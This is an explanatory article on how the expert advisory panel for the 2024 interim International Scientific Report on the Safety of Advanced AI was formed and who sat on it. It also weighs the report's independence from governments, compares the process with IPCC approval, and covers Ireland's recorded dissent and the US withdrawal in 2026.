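# The Expert Advisory Panel of the 2024 Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI

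## How the panel was created and how the contributors were chosen

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* surveys research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause, and how well technical methods guard against that harm. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023 at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its Chair. An interim version came out on 17 May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul, and the full report followed in January 2025. The interim report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no policy recommendations. In its publication-day press release for the interim report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government described the aim as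 "a single source of information" for policymakers around the world.

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counts 75 contributing experts. Thirty-two of them sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations each sent one nominee. The panel advised and did not write. A writing group of 16 drafted the text, 26 senior advisers guided the writers, and a Secretariat of UK officials ran the process. (Panel, writers and senior advisers make 74, so the figure of 75 seems to take in Bengio and leave out the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, or the reverse.)

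### From the summit to the February announcement

The UK government promised an advisory panel "comprising representatives from countries attending the Summit and other partner countries" in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit. The countries at the summit had agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the most advanced models of the day, and the UK undertook to publish it before the next summit. The statement did not specify which partner countries would join the panel, how many seats it would have or who would fill them.

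On 1 February 2024, Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, and Bengio presented the panel's 32 members at Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montréal. The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, replaced the project's original title, "State of the Science", and set out a two-stage timetable, with first findings before the Seoul summit and a second edition for a later summit in France. Alongside it, the government published a short rulebook, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024), which is the source of most public information about how contributors were selected. The government said it took inspiration from similar bodies, naming the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. However, it did not negotiate the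 rules with the other countries. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK established the procedures "unilaterally". The rules appeared 91 days after the November statement and 106 days before the interim report was published.

The UK gave slightly different accounts of which countries were entitled to a seat. Under the rules, the panel has 31 nominees from "each nation present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN, which adds up only if the EU counts as a nation. The press release of the same day refers instead to nations "invited" to the summit. The difference matters for New Zealand, which had a member on the panel but is not among the 29 countries that the November statement lists, along with the EU, as represented at Bletchley. New Zealand may have been invited but not attended, or it may have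 joined as one of the "partner countries". The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the official web page for the interim report, also refers to invited nations, which favours the first explanation. In either case, the summit's guest list, which the UK drew up as host before the panel existed, largely determined which countries could nominate a member.

### Who chose whom

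| Group | Members | Who chose them | Criteria in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | The UK government | None |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 30 governments, the EU and the UN, one each | None specific to nominees |
| Writing group | 16 | The Chair, with advice from the Secretariat | A range of backgrounds and expertise, in line with the report's principles |
| Senior advisers | 26 | The Chair | In line with the report's principles |
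| Secretariat | UK officials and one member from Mila | The UK government supplied the officials | None |

In its November statement, the UK cited two credentials for Bengio, the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science) and a seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The February rules set out the Chair's powers, including the final say on the text, but contain no procedure for appointing a Chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his own site, Bengio describes his job as part of "an international mandate" from the countries at Bletchley. That is a fair description of the report, which those countries had agreed to support, but the UK chose the Chair. In a later letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, likewise distinguished between the nations present, which supported a report, and the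 UK, which commissioned it "as host of the Summit".

The rules contain one sentence on how panel members are selected: "Participation in the panel is determined by nominations from nations." The Secretariat was to form the panel with the countries concerned, and membership was to be reviewed after each summit. The rules do not require nominees to be scientists, to work on AI, or to be independent of the government that nominates them. They also set no common method of nomination, so a government could run a competition, ask its national academy, or send a ministry official.

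The rules required the Chair to choose the writers and senior advisers "in line with these objectives and principles". One of those principles is that the process should be "inclusive of experts across a breadth of views" and, where relevant, seek a diversity of backgrounds. The paragraph on the panel has no such requirement, although on paper the principle covers the whole process, including the choice of nominees. But 32 separate bodies each picked one person, and the rules mention no power to reject a nominee or ask for another. Any balance among the nominees of different governments would have come from luck or from quiet diplomacy by the Secretariat.

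Few public sources explain why individual members were chosen, and the explanation for Brazil's member comes closest to giving a reason. According to *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the University of São Paulo's newspaper, Jornal da USP, the summit left each country to appoint an expert, and Brazil's science ministry then invited André Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho because of his expertise in the area. This reason is very general, and it comes from Carvalho's university rather than the ministry.

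Other accounts name, at most, the body that chose the member. Germany's government appointed Antonio Krüger as its representative, according to *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*, a press release from DFKI, the research centre he runs. The Department of Information and Communications Technology nominated the Philippines' member, according to SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecoms magazine, in a piece it took from another website. De Miguel's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* presents Oliver as Spain's representative and cites her 25 years of research, but does not name the body that chose her. The interim report marks Kenya's member as "Interim", which suggests that Kenya had not settled on a permanent nominee by May 2024. None of these accounts mentions an open call, a shortlist or a second candidate. Ministries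 probably invited most members directly, though this generalises from only a handful of the 30 countries.

Bengio appointed the writers and the senior advisers. Under the rules, the writers should have "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". The rules set no number of writers or application procedure, but they require that the writers' names be published and that they share credit for the report. The Secretariat handled their recruitment and advised on the make-up of the group. For the selection of senior advisers, the rules give it only a general duty to advise the Chair. The senior advisers were to give the writers "direction, advice, and support", and Bengio credits them with "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". The rules do not mention the post of scientific lead, which went to Mindermann, a colleague of Bengio's at Mila.

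The Secretariat was based in the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body for research on advanced AI. According to the contributor list, it also included one person from outside government, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila. The Secretariat collated the panel's comments, coordinated the resulting edits, and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for a policy audience, so a nominee's comment on a draft passed through UK officials before it could change the text.

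### What the panel did

Under the rules the panel had to meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio in the chair, and to give feedback on drafts. It then received a near-final version, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in the report. The job went on after publication. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the official list of members, expects them to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and de Miguel described the same duty in February 2024. (That list is a poor guide to the panel of 2024, since the government last updated it in July 2025 and it now includes a member from the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, as well as several replacements.)

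In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope and later providing feedback on the full draft". These two rounds of advice are consistent with the minimum of two meetings. The nominees therefore had a say in whether to restrict the report to general-purpose AI, although the Chair made the decision. If the panel started work when the UK announced it, both rounds had to fit into fifteen weeks. Some members may have started sooner, since Carvalho was invited at the end of 2023.

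Carvalho described a panel that did more than the minimum. He told Jornal da USP that it met regularly and reviewed drafts repeatedly, and that each expert had to suggest changes. He said the senior advisers and the "editors", presumably the writing group, joined only later. If he is right, the nominees were discussing the report before its writers were in place. But he was speaking in March 2025, after the full report had come out, and did not distinguish between the work on the two editions.

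The effect of the advice is harder to establish. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, said in the UK government's publication-day press release that he was glad to see his "major suggestions" in the text, "from the beginning to the final version", but he did not list them. An article in SAMENA Trends credits Dominic Ligot, the Philippines' nominee, with contributions on jobs in developing economies, the gap between countries in AI research, and fake content. The interim report has sections on all three, but the article is about the full report of 2025, and a survey of AI risks would surely have covered labour markets and deepfakes without him. Tracing a nominee's influence would require comparing the drafts with the comments, and the UK published neither with the report.

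Under the rules, the writing group drafts the report, the Chair oversees the work, and the panel advises. Some descriptions from the time gave the panel a bigger role. Bengio said at the February announcement that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". The UK government's web page for the interim report describes the panel as overseeing the work, and de Miguel describes it as publishing the report.

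### Readers outside the process

The interim report's acknowledgements thank five UK-based organisations for "support, comments, and feedback". They are the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks; the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group; and the UK AI Safety Institute. They also give special thanks to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley.

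Some of these organisations were not entirely outside the project. The AI Safety Institute hosted the Secretariat, and the Alan Turing Institute also supplied one of the writers and one of the senior advisers. All five organisations are British, although the project was promoted for its international reach. The acknowledgements do not distinguish people who read the whole draft from people who answered a question about a single passage. In his closing note, Bengio mentions "expert input we needed on particular sections", some of it from "a very limited set of civil society organisations", which suggests that at least some of the help was limited to particular passages. Samuelson, for example, may well have helped with the section on copyright.

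Bengio restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers and the experts he needed for particular sections, and excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Pouget and colleagues list among the limitations of the process that the public had no way to submit views. Bengio called for evidence only when the interim report was published, in a note asking companies and civil society groups to email the Secretariat with material for the full report. He attributed several of the procedural choices behind the interim version to a lack of time.

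The round of comment that followed was wider but may not have been open either. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry and research association, says it was one of only 80 organisations worldwide invited to contribute to the 2025 report, and that it set up a sub-committee to respond because the material was confidential.

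## Who the 32 nominees and the authors were

Half of the nominees worked for a government, the EU or the UN when the interim report came out. Eight worked at universities or research institutes and three at companies, and five belonged to bodies that are hard to classify. By contrast, most of the writers and senior advisers were academics, and nearly half worked at institutions in the United States.

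### The nominees by employer

The table sorts the nominees by the affiliation printed in Bengio's interim report. "Government" covers ministries, the offices of government science advisers, and state agencies, including research funders and industry regulators. Public universities count as universities. Where an affiliation is vague, the job titles in the UK government's web list help clarify it. Nigeria's entry, for example, reads only "Innovation and Digital Economy", but the web list identifies Olubunmi Ajala as technical adviser to the minister for that area.

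| Employer | Country or body | Nominee | Affiliation in the interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Canada | Mona Nemer | Chief Science Advisor of Canada |
| Government | France | Guillaume Avrin | General Directorate of Enterprises |
| Government | Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Science Foundation Ireland |
| Government | Israel | Ziv Katzir | Israel Innovation Authority |
| Government | Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Ministry of Information Communications Technology and Digital Economy |
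| Government | New Zealand | Gill Jolly | Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment |
| Government | Nigeria | Olubunmi Ajala | Innovation and Digital Economy |
| Government | Saudi Arabia | Fahad Albalawi | Saudi Authority for Data and Artificial Intelligence |
| Government | Singapore | Denise Wong | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Government | Switzerland | Christian Busch | Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research |
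| Government | Turkey | Ahmet Halit Hatip | Ministry of Industry and Technology |
| Government | United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, Prime Minister's Office |
| Government | United Kingdom | Angela McLean | Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
| Government | United States | Saif M. Khan | Department of Commerce |
| International body | European Union | Juha Heikkilä | DG Connect |
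| International body | United Nations | Amandeep Gill | UN Tech Envoy |
| University or institute | Brazil | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | University of São Paulo |
| University or institute | Chile | Raquel Pezoa Rivera | Federico Santa María Technical University |
| University or institute | China | Yi Zeng | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| University or institute | Germany | Antonio Krüger | German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence |
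| University or institute | India | Balaraman Ravindran | Indian Institute of Technology, Madras |
| University or institute | Italy | Andrea Monti | University of Chieti-Pescara |
| University or institute | South Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee | Seoul National University |
| University or institute | Spain | Nuria Oliver | ELLIS Alicante |
| Company | Japan | Hiroaki Kitano | Sony Group |
| Company | Mexico | José Ramón López Portillo | Q Element |
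| Company | Philippines | Dominic Ligot | CirroLytix |
| Hard to place | Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) |
| Hard to place | Indonesia | Hammam Riza | KORIKA |
| Hard to place | Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy |
| Hard to place | Rwanda | Crystal Rugege | National Center for AI and Innovation Policy |
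| Hard to place | Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine |

Fourteen of the 30 national nominees worked for their governments, and the EU and UN officials bring the total to 16 of 32. Among the 14, Nemer, McLean and Jolly were science advisers. Hatip ran EU and foreign relations at Turkey's industry ministry, Alserkal was a research analyst in the Emirati prime minister's office, and Avrin was France's national coordinator for AI. Government officials can also have scientific training, and the interim report lists seven of the 14 as "Dr." It uses titles unevenly, though, and gives none to Carvalho, a professor.

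Monti, one of the eight nominees at universities and institutes, was a professor of digital law rather than a computer scientist. The eight nominees' institutions also differed in their ties to the state. ELLIS Alicante, which Oliver directs, is a private non-profit foundation, according to de Miguel, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution.

Few panel members came from industry. Kitano was Sony's chief technology officer, López Portillo was co-founder and chair of Q Element, and Ligot was founder and head of CirroLytix. *An International AI Panel* (ArnoldIT, 2024), a technology blog post, noted that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were absent. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024), however, introduced the panel as "industry experts" and gave Kitano and the UN's technology envoy as examples.

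The government count depends on how the five hard cases are classified. CSIRO is both a government agency and a research organisation. The Dutch council advises the government, but Sheikh was a research fellow there and has the title of professor. Molchanovskyi chaired an expert committee, which is rarely a full-time job, so he probably had another employer. KORIKA's full name describes it as a body for collaborative research and industrial innovation. Rugege's centre works on policy and has a national title. Counting all five as government would raise the number of officials from half the panel to 21, about two thirds, so half is the cautious figure.

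### Where the number 30 comes from

The 30 countries are the 29 in the UK government's November 2023 statement plus New Zealand, which was not represented at the summit, according to the public broadcaster RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). Landi was therefore off by one in writing that the nominees came from 30 nations "who attended".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement on the risks of AI published by the UK government, has a shorter list of 28 countries and the EU. All 28 countries had a nominee on the panel. Mexico and New Zealand also had nominees, but Mexico is not on the list, and New Zealand joined only on 23 October 2024, five months after the interim report. At the February announcement, Donelan and Bengio both described the participants as the countries that had agreed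 to the Declaration, which was true of every other country on the panel.

The panel was also two people short when the UK announced it. In its press release, the UK government promised "32 prominent international figures", but the list that ArnoldIT copied the next day has "Awaiting nomination" beside Kenya and the Philippines. Kerema and Ligot had filled those seats by May, possibly too late for the discussion of the report's scope.

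### Regions, writers and senior advisers

The introduction to Bengio's interim report describes the 30 nations as coming "from all UN Regional Groups", the five blocs the UN uses to distribute seats on many of its bodies. This is correct, although Ukraine is the only one from the Eastern European group. The next table groups the writers and senior advisers the same way, based on the location of their institutions rather than their nationality.

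| UN regional group | Nominees | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not assigned to a country | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The "others" in the top row are Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Turkey takes part in two UN groups but is counted here with Western Europe, as in UN elections, and Hong Kong is counted with China. The bottom row contains the EU and UN nominees, an adviser from the International Monetary Fund, and Vidushi Marda, whose organisation, REAL ML, has no country in the contributor list.

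Ten of the 16 writers worked at organisations based in the US, counting Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group with staff in several countries. The other six worked in Canada, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, mainland China and Hong Kong. Eight writers were at universities, including two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two were at the research institutes Mila and the Alan Turing Institute. The remaining six came from think tanks, non-profits and similar organisations, such as the Brookings Institution, Mozilla and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. The lead writer, Daniel Privitera, was from the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. No writer was affiliated with a government ministry or a leading developer of AI models.

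The senior advisers were even more academic, with 19 of the 26 working at universities and two at research institutes. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Turing Award winner. Ten advisers were based in the US, five in the UK, and the rest in countries including Brazil, Chile, Nigeria and South Korea.

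A few advisers had links to governments or companies. David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government research funder. Paul Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung left the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for Meta. According to Bengio's contributor list, both advised on the report before taking those jobs. This matters in Fung's case because Bengio had kept companies out of the interim process.

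Of the 42 writers and senior advisers, 20 were at US institutions, while the US had only one of the 32 nominees. Three of the 42 were at Stanford, and there were two each at MIT, Princeton, Berkeley, ETH Zurich, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the Alan Turing Institute. Only one writer was at Mila, but Bengio, Mindermann and the Secretariat's outside member also worked there.

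Judging by these lists, Bengio probably reached 75 experts by adding himself, as Chair, to the 74 nominees, writers and senior advisers. That count would leave out Mindermann, whom one printing of the interim report calls "scientific coordinator" and another "scientific lead". The full report of January 2025 includes him in its total of 96, which consists of the Chair, 33 panel members, the scientific lead, the lead writer, 28 other writers and 32 senior advisers. Counted the same way, the interim report had 76 experts.

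### Changes to the panel after May 2024

Thirty of the 32 nominees were still on the panel in January 2025, when the UK government's science and technology department published the full report. Nusu Mwamanzi had replaced Kerema, who was from the same ministry, in Kenya's seat. Chris Johnson, the department's adviser, had replaced McLean, the adviser to the whole government, in the UK's seat. The OECD gained a seat and sent Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation. Among the authors, all 16 writers stayed and 13 more joined. Christiano was the only senior adviser to leave, and seven people joined the senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

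Several nominees appear under new employers in the January list. Fox had moved from CSIRO to the University of New South Wales, and López Portillo from Q Element to LobsterTel. Monti appears under his university in May 2024, but in January he is listed as a legal expert for the undersecretary for digital transformation in the Italian prime minister's office. He may have taken a new job, or he may have held both posts and listed a different one each time. If he already worked for the government in May 2024, 15 national nominees were in government then.

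The totals change very little when the panel is sorted again by the January affiliations. Fifteen national nominees worked for governments, eight worked at universities and institutes, three worked at companies, and four were hard to classify. Including the nominees of the EU, the UN and the OECD, officials held 18 of the 33 seats.

The panel kept changing after that. The UK government updated its web list of members on 4 July 2025, and Australia's seat went back to CSIRO. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page since updated, names Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, as the country's representative for the next edition. That edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), does not list the US among the nominating countries.

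## Whether the report was independent of governments

Bengio and the UK government presented the report as the work of scientists, free of state control. In the statement that launched the project, *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), the UK government wrote that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report. Bengio writes in his foreword to the interim version that the UK agreed "the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". According to the executive summary, the experts who wrote the text, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". A disclaimer at the front adds that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

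These claims are about the writers. Nobody claimed that the nominees were independent of the governments that nominated them, and about half of the panel were officials. The rules largely support the claims about the writers. They give the Chair, Bengio, "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. Strictly speaking, the discretion was therefore Bengio's, and he decided how much of it the writers had.

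The ban on policy recommendations also supports the case for independence. Governments have less reason to pressure writers who don't tell them what to do, and Pouget and colleagues argue that an assessment should avoid prescribing actions to "retain scientific credibility and avoid becoming entangled in global politics". But the ban itself came from outside the writing group. On his own site, Bengio says that the report makes no recommendations "as requested". The writers don't seem to have found the ban very confining. In their conclusion they come close to giving advice when they invoke the precautionary principle to argue that agreement on the risks, and money to deal with them, are urgently needed.

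### The UK's hold on the process

The UK chose the Chair and wrote the rules. It also supplied the officials who coordinated edits after the panel had commented. The rules do not define "coordinating edits". The officials may have forwarded comments to the writers, or they may have drafted the new wording themselves, which would have given civil servants a much larger part in the text.

The UK also owned the copyright, and its science department gave the report a number in its own research series. Ownership could have mattered before publication, but it hardly mattered afterwards because the licence lets anyone reuse the text. The UK government's rules do not include whether to publish among the Chair's decisions. Under these rules, the UK might have been able to hold back a report it disliked, although there is no sign that it considered this, and a missing report would have been hard to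 explain at the Seoul summit.

The same rules provide for an open process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". They do not specify which governments could invoke this exception or who would decide whether it applies. The exception limits what outsiders can learn about the process but doesn't by itself give anyone power over the text.

Bengio had his own ties to the UK government. In September 2023, before the summit, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce named him to its advisory board alongside figures from the UK's national security community. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which later thanked him for serving on its External Advisory Board. Other members of that board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So the Chair was advising the institute that hosted his Secretariat. An advisory seat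 is a fairly weak tie and doesn't show that he deferred to anyone. Still, the rules call for transparency about contributors' "interests", and the interim report's contributor list gives only his university and Mila.

The report also looked like a government document. Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, each wrote a foreword, which appears after Bengio's.

The main published objection comes from Pouget and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's Martin School. They complain that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. They present this as a reason the process was "not wholly inclusive", since other governments had no part in writing the rules, rather than as evidence that the UK steered the findings.

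They wanted independent academics to keep editorial control of a successor report on advanced AI, with governments limited to tasks such as endorsing the questions. But they called the UK institute's knowledgeable secretariat "a significant boon". Their critique was not fully external, since one of its 24 co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was also a writer of the interim report.

### Could a government change or block a sentence?

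The report's independence depends mainly on whether a government could change or remove a sentence that the Chair wanted to keep. Much of the evidence so far is circumstantial. The UK could have set up the whole process without having any power over the findings, and governments could have been allowed to rewrite them even if the process had been more international.

In the UK government's press release of February 2024, Bengio said of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but by May he was stressing the complete independence of the scientists. The statements are compatible only if having a hand in the writing means giving advice, which is a generous reading. They also had different audiences. In February the UK was presenting a panel of government nominees and wanted their countries to feel involved, while in May Bengio was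 addressing readers who might suspect those countries of interfering.

The rules, which date from the same day as the February remark, support what he said in May. A disagreement over the text was to go through these steps:

1. The nominees comment on drafts at panel meetings, which Bengio chairs.
2. The Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates edits.
3. Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring the nominees to a consensus.
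4. If they fail, Bengio makes the final decision on the substance.
5. The nominees receive a near-final version.
6. Any nominee who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

No nominee had a veto at any step, and Bengio could keep a sentence even if all 32 objected to it. The UK's nominee, Angela McLean, had the same formal rights as the others, but the UK was the only government that also had officials handling the comments.

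Informal influence is harder to rule out. The second and third steps gave persistent nominees a chance to get sentences softened, and Bengio, who as Chair was supposed to seek consensus, had a reason to give way on points he considered minor. He also needed governments' goodwill, since the nominees were expected to promote the findings at home and a further edition would need support. None of this shows that he gave way, but "full discretion" meant only that he had the final say, and the text could have changed a good deal before he needed to use it.

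### The contrast with the IPCC

The procedure for the interim report does not include line-by-line approval by governments, the step that gives them most of their power in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which helped inspire the UK's rules. In a fact sheet on how it approves reports, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most people read, line by line. They adopt a synthesis report section by section. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without discussing individual lines.

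The scientists take part in the approval session to make sure that any change to the summary fits the underlying report. But the authors may also alter the chapters, even after governments have accepted them, to keep them consistent with the summary that governments approved.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers by consensus, as *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) explains, so a few determined delegations can hold up a passage. *Changing climate change* examines one example, the IPCC's handling of the "carbon budget", which is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. At the approval session in September 2013, large developing countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions. Critics also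 objected that a figure showing temperature rising almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions ignored other greenhouse gases. The scientists had expected resistance because of rumours and review comments, and had prepared their chapter accordingly. Governments did approve the carbon budget, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

If three nominees had raised the same objections to the interim report on AI, Bengio could have listened to them, kept the figure, and printed their objections at the back.

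One benefit of the IPCC's method is that a government that has publicly agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a 2025 paper, describes approval as a way to secure governments' buy-in and notes that governments agree to accept the reports as definitive. As the paper's title suggests, a government's approval doesn't guarantee that its own legislators absorb the message. Pouget and colleagues likewise credit the high level of political buy-in with bringing IPCC findings directly into national and international policy.

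One drawback of the IPCC process is the time it takes. Pouget and colleagues say a cycle lasts five to seven years, whereas Bengio's team produced the interim report in about six months. A report on general-purpose AI that took five years would describe systems that were no longer in use.

Line-by-line approval by governments may also make a report less candid. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on the subject said that the IPCC's consensus structure had left it open to pressure from governments with an interest in conservative risk estimates. Pouget and colleagues mention a similar accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They see the danger as greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, as when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of the interim report deals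 with this kind of uncertainty, including on risks such as loss of control over AI, about which experts disagree sharply. If governments had had to approve the report line by line, they would have bargained over those passages.

The interim report's design avoided that bargaining, but it left every government free to ignore the result. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's writers, calls the report series the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), and argues that it should not take on the separate job of forming a scientific consensus. But he also writes that the full report of January 2025 had "the endorsement of 30 nations", which overstates what those nations did. Each had nominated someone to an advisory panel. If one of the writers can describe nomination as endorsement, ministers and journalists probably do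 so too, and the report gains some political weight that no government agreed to give it.

The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, may be a closer comparison than the IPCC. It is one of the models that Pouget and colleagues describe. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports. The UN General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which adds legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would work as well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee does not address the economic benefits of the technology.

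### Ireland's objections

The public can see the dispute procedure in use on one page, headed "Differing views", near the end of the interim report. Both of its entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

His first objection was that the general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report describes the future of AI as not predetermined. But he thought its language could give the impression that the outlook for humanity was "bleak no matter what steps are taken", and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

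In the other entry he asked for two additions to future editions. The first was a technical and socio-technical assessment of how generative AI affects society, in areas such as education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem. It was to cover technical solutions and the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. The second was an explanation of why human rights assessments matter and how they help reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys an AI system. He called leaving this out "a significant omission".

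The page is decent evidence that the last steps of the procedure worked as written. Seoighe, a government's nominee, disliked the tone of the whole report, failed to get it changed to his satisfaction, and had his objection recorded in a note at the back. Bengio published the criticism, though he could presumably have talked Seoighe out of it or put it in a footnote. The entries are in the third person ("Noted concern that..."), so someone, probably in the Secretariat, seems to have summarised what Seoighe said. It is unknown how closely Seoighe approved the summary.

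This was an easy test of independence, however. Ireland had no obvious national interest in a more cheerful report, and satisfying a complaint about tone would not require giving up a finding. Stronger evidence would be a failed attempt by a nominee from a country with large AI companies to remove an unwelcome claim about those companies. The page records no such attempt, and it includes nothing from the other 31 nominees.

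The panel members may have stayed silent because they were content with the text, short of time or unwilling to disagree in public, or because the writers had already made the changes they wanted. The "major suggestions" that Yi Zeng was glad to find in the text may have been good ones. Without the drafts and the panel's comments, a reader cannot tell good advice from political pressure. The IPCC does better, at least by Bommasani's account, because its reports attach comments that reflect dissent from authors and reviewers.

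### The United States and the 2026 edition

In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Panel members, senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writing team and the Chair took up their comments "where appropriate". The panel's role was smaller than in 2024, when it also helped to shape the report's scope. The UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, still supplied most of the Secretariat, with nine named staff to Mila's five.

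The US government commented on earlier versions of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. His summary of the report gives the number of nominating nations as 29, one fewer than before.

The US government's reasons are not public, and the Commerce Department, which had supplied the US nominee in 2024, did not answer a request for comment. The government may have objected to the report's content. But it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that the US had opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives at the UN Security Council. A government with that policy might well have refused to put its name to any international report on AI, regardless of its content.

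The US, home to most of the leading AI developers, withheld its support, and the report appeared anyway. This is stronger evidence than Ireland's note about whether governments had a veto. But it concerns the 2026 process, and the rules of February 2024 applied only to the first report and its interim version. It also doesn't show whether American comments changed the text before the US declined to support it.

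Bengio said the US declined to sign, but the 2024 rules have no step at which a government signs anything. Either the later process added one, or signing meant agreeing to be listed as a nominating country. In both cases, governments seem to have come to treat being listed as a form of support that they could withdraw.

Line-by-line approval might not have kept US support either. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) reports that governments adopted the IPCC's summary on global warming of 1.5°C in October 2018 after a week of negotiations, with long arguments over knowledge gaps and equity. The US took part in that consensus process but refused to endorse the findings.

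## Whether the right people were represented

The best argument for the panel's breadth is that it included nominees from both the United States (Saif Khan) and China (Yi Zeng). The older Global Partnership on AI had 28 countries and the EU as members, but not China.

The panel also had members from Africa, Latin America and Asia. Its 30 countries held well over half of the world's population, mainly because they included India and China. The UK filled all but two of the panel's seats in three months. The interim report surveyed research on one type of AI, and for that purpose 32 advisers, drawn from every UN region, were a fairly broad check on 16 writers, most of whom worked in the US. Pouget and colleagues, who criticise the process, still call the result the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

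The UK government also called the report "inclusive", which is harder to defend. But few people have criticised in print who sat on the panel, and general complaints about who controls AI governance are not evidence about this panel's membership.

### Countries

Pouget and colleagues correctly object that only a few dozen countries took part, "largely high-income". By the World Bank's classification at the time, 19 of the 30 countries were high-income and only one, Rwanda, was low-income. More than 160 UN members had no nominee.

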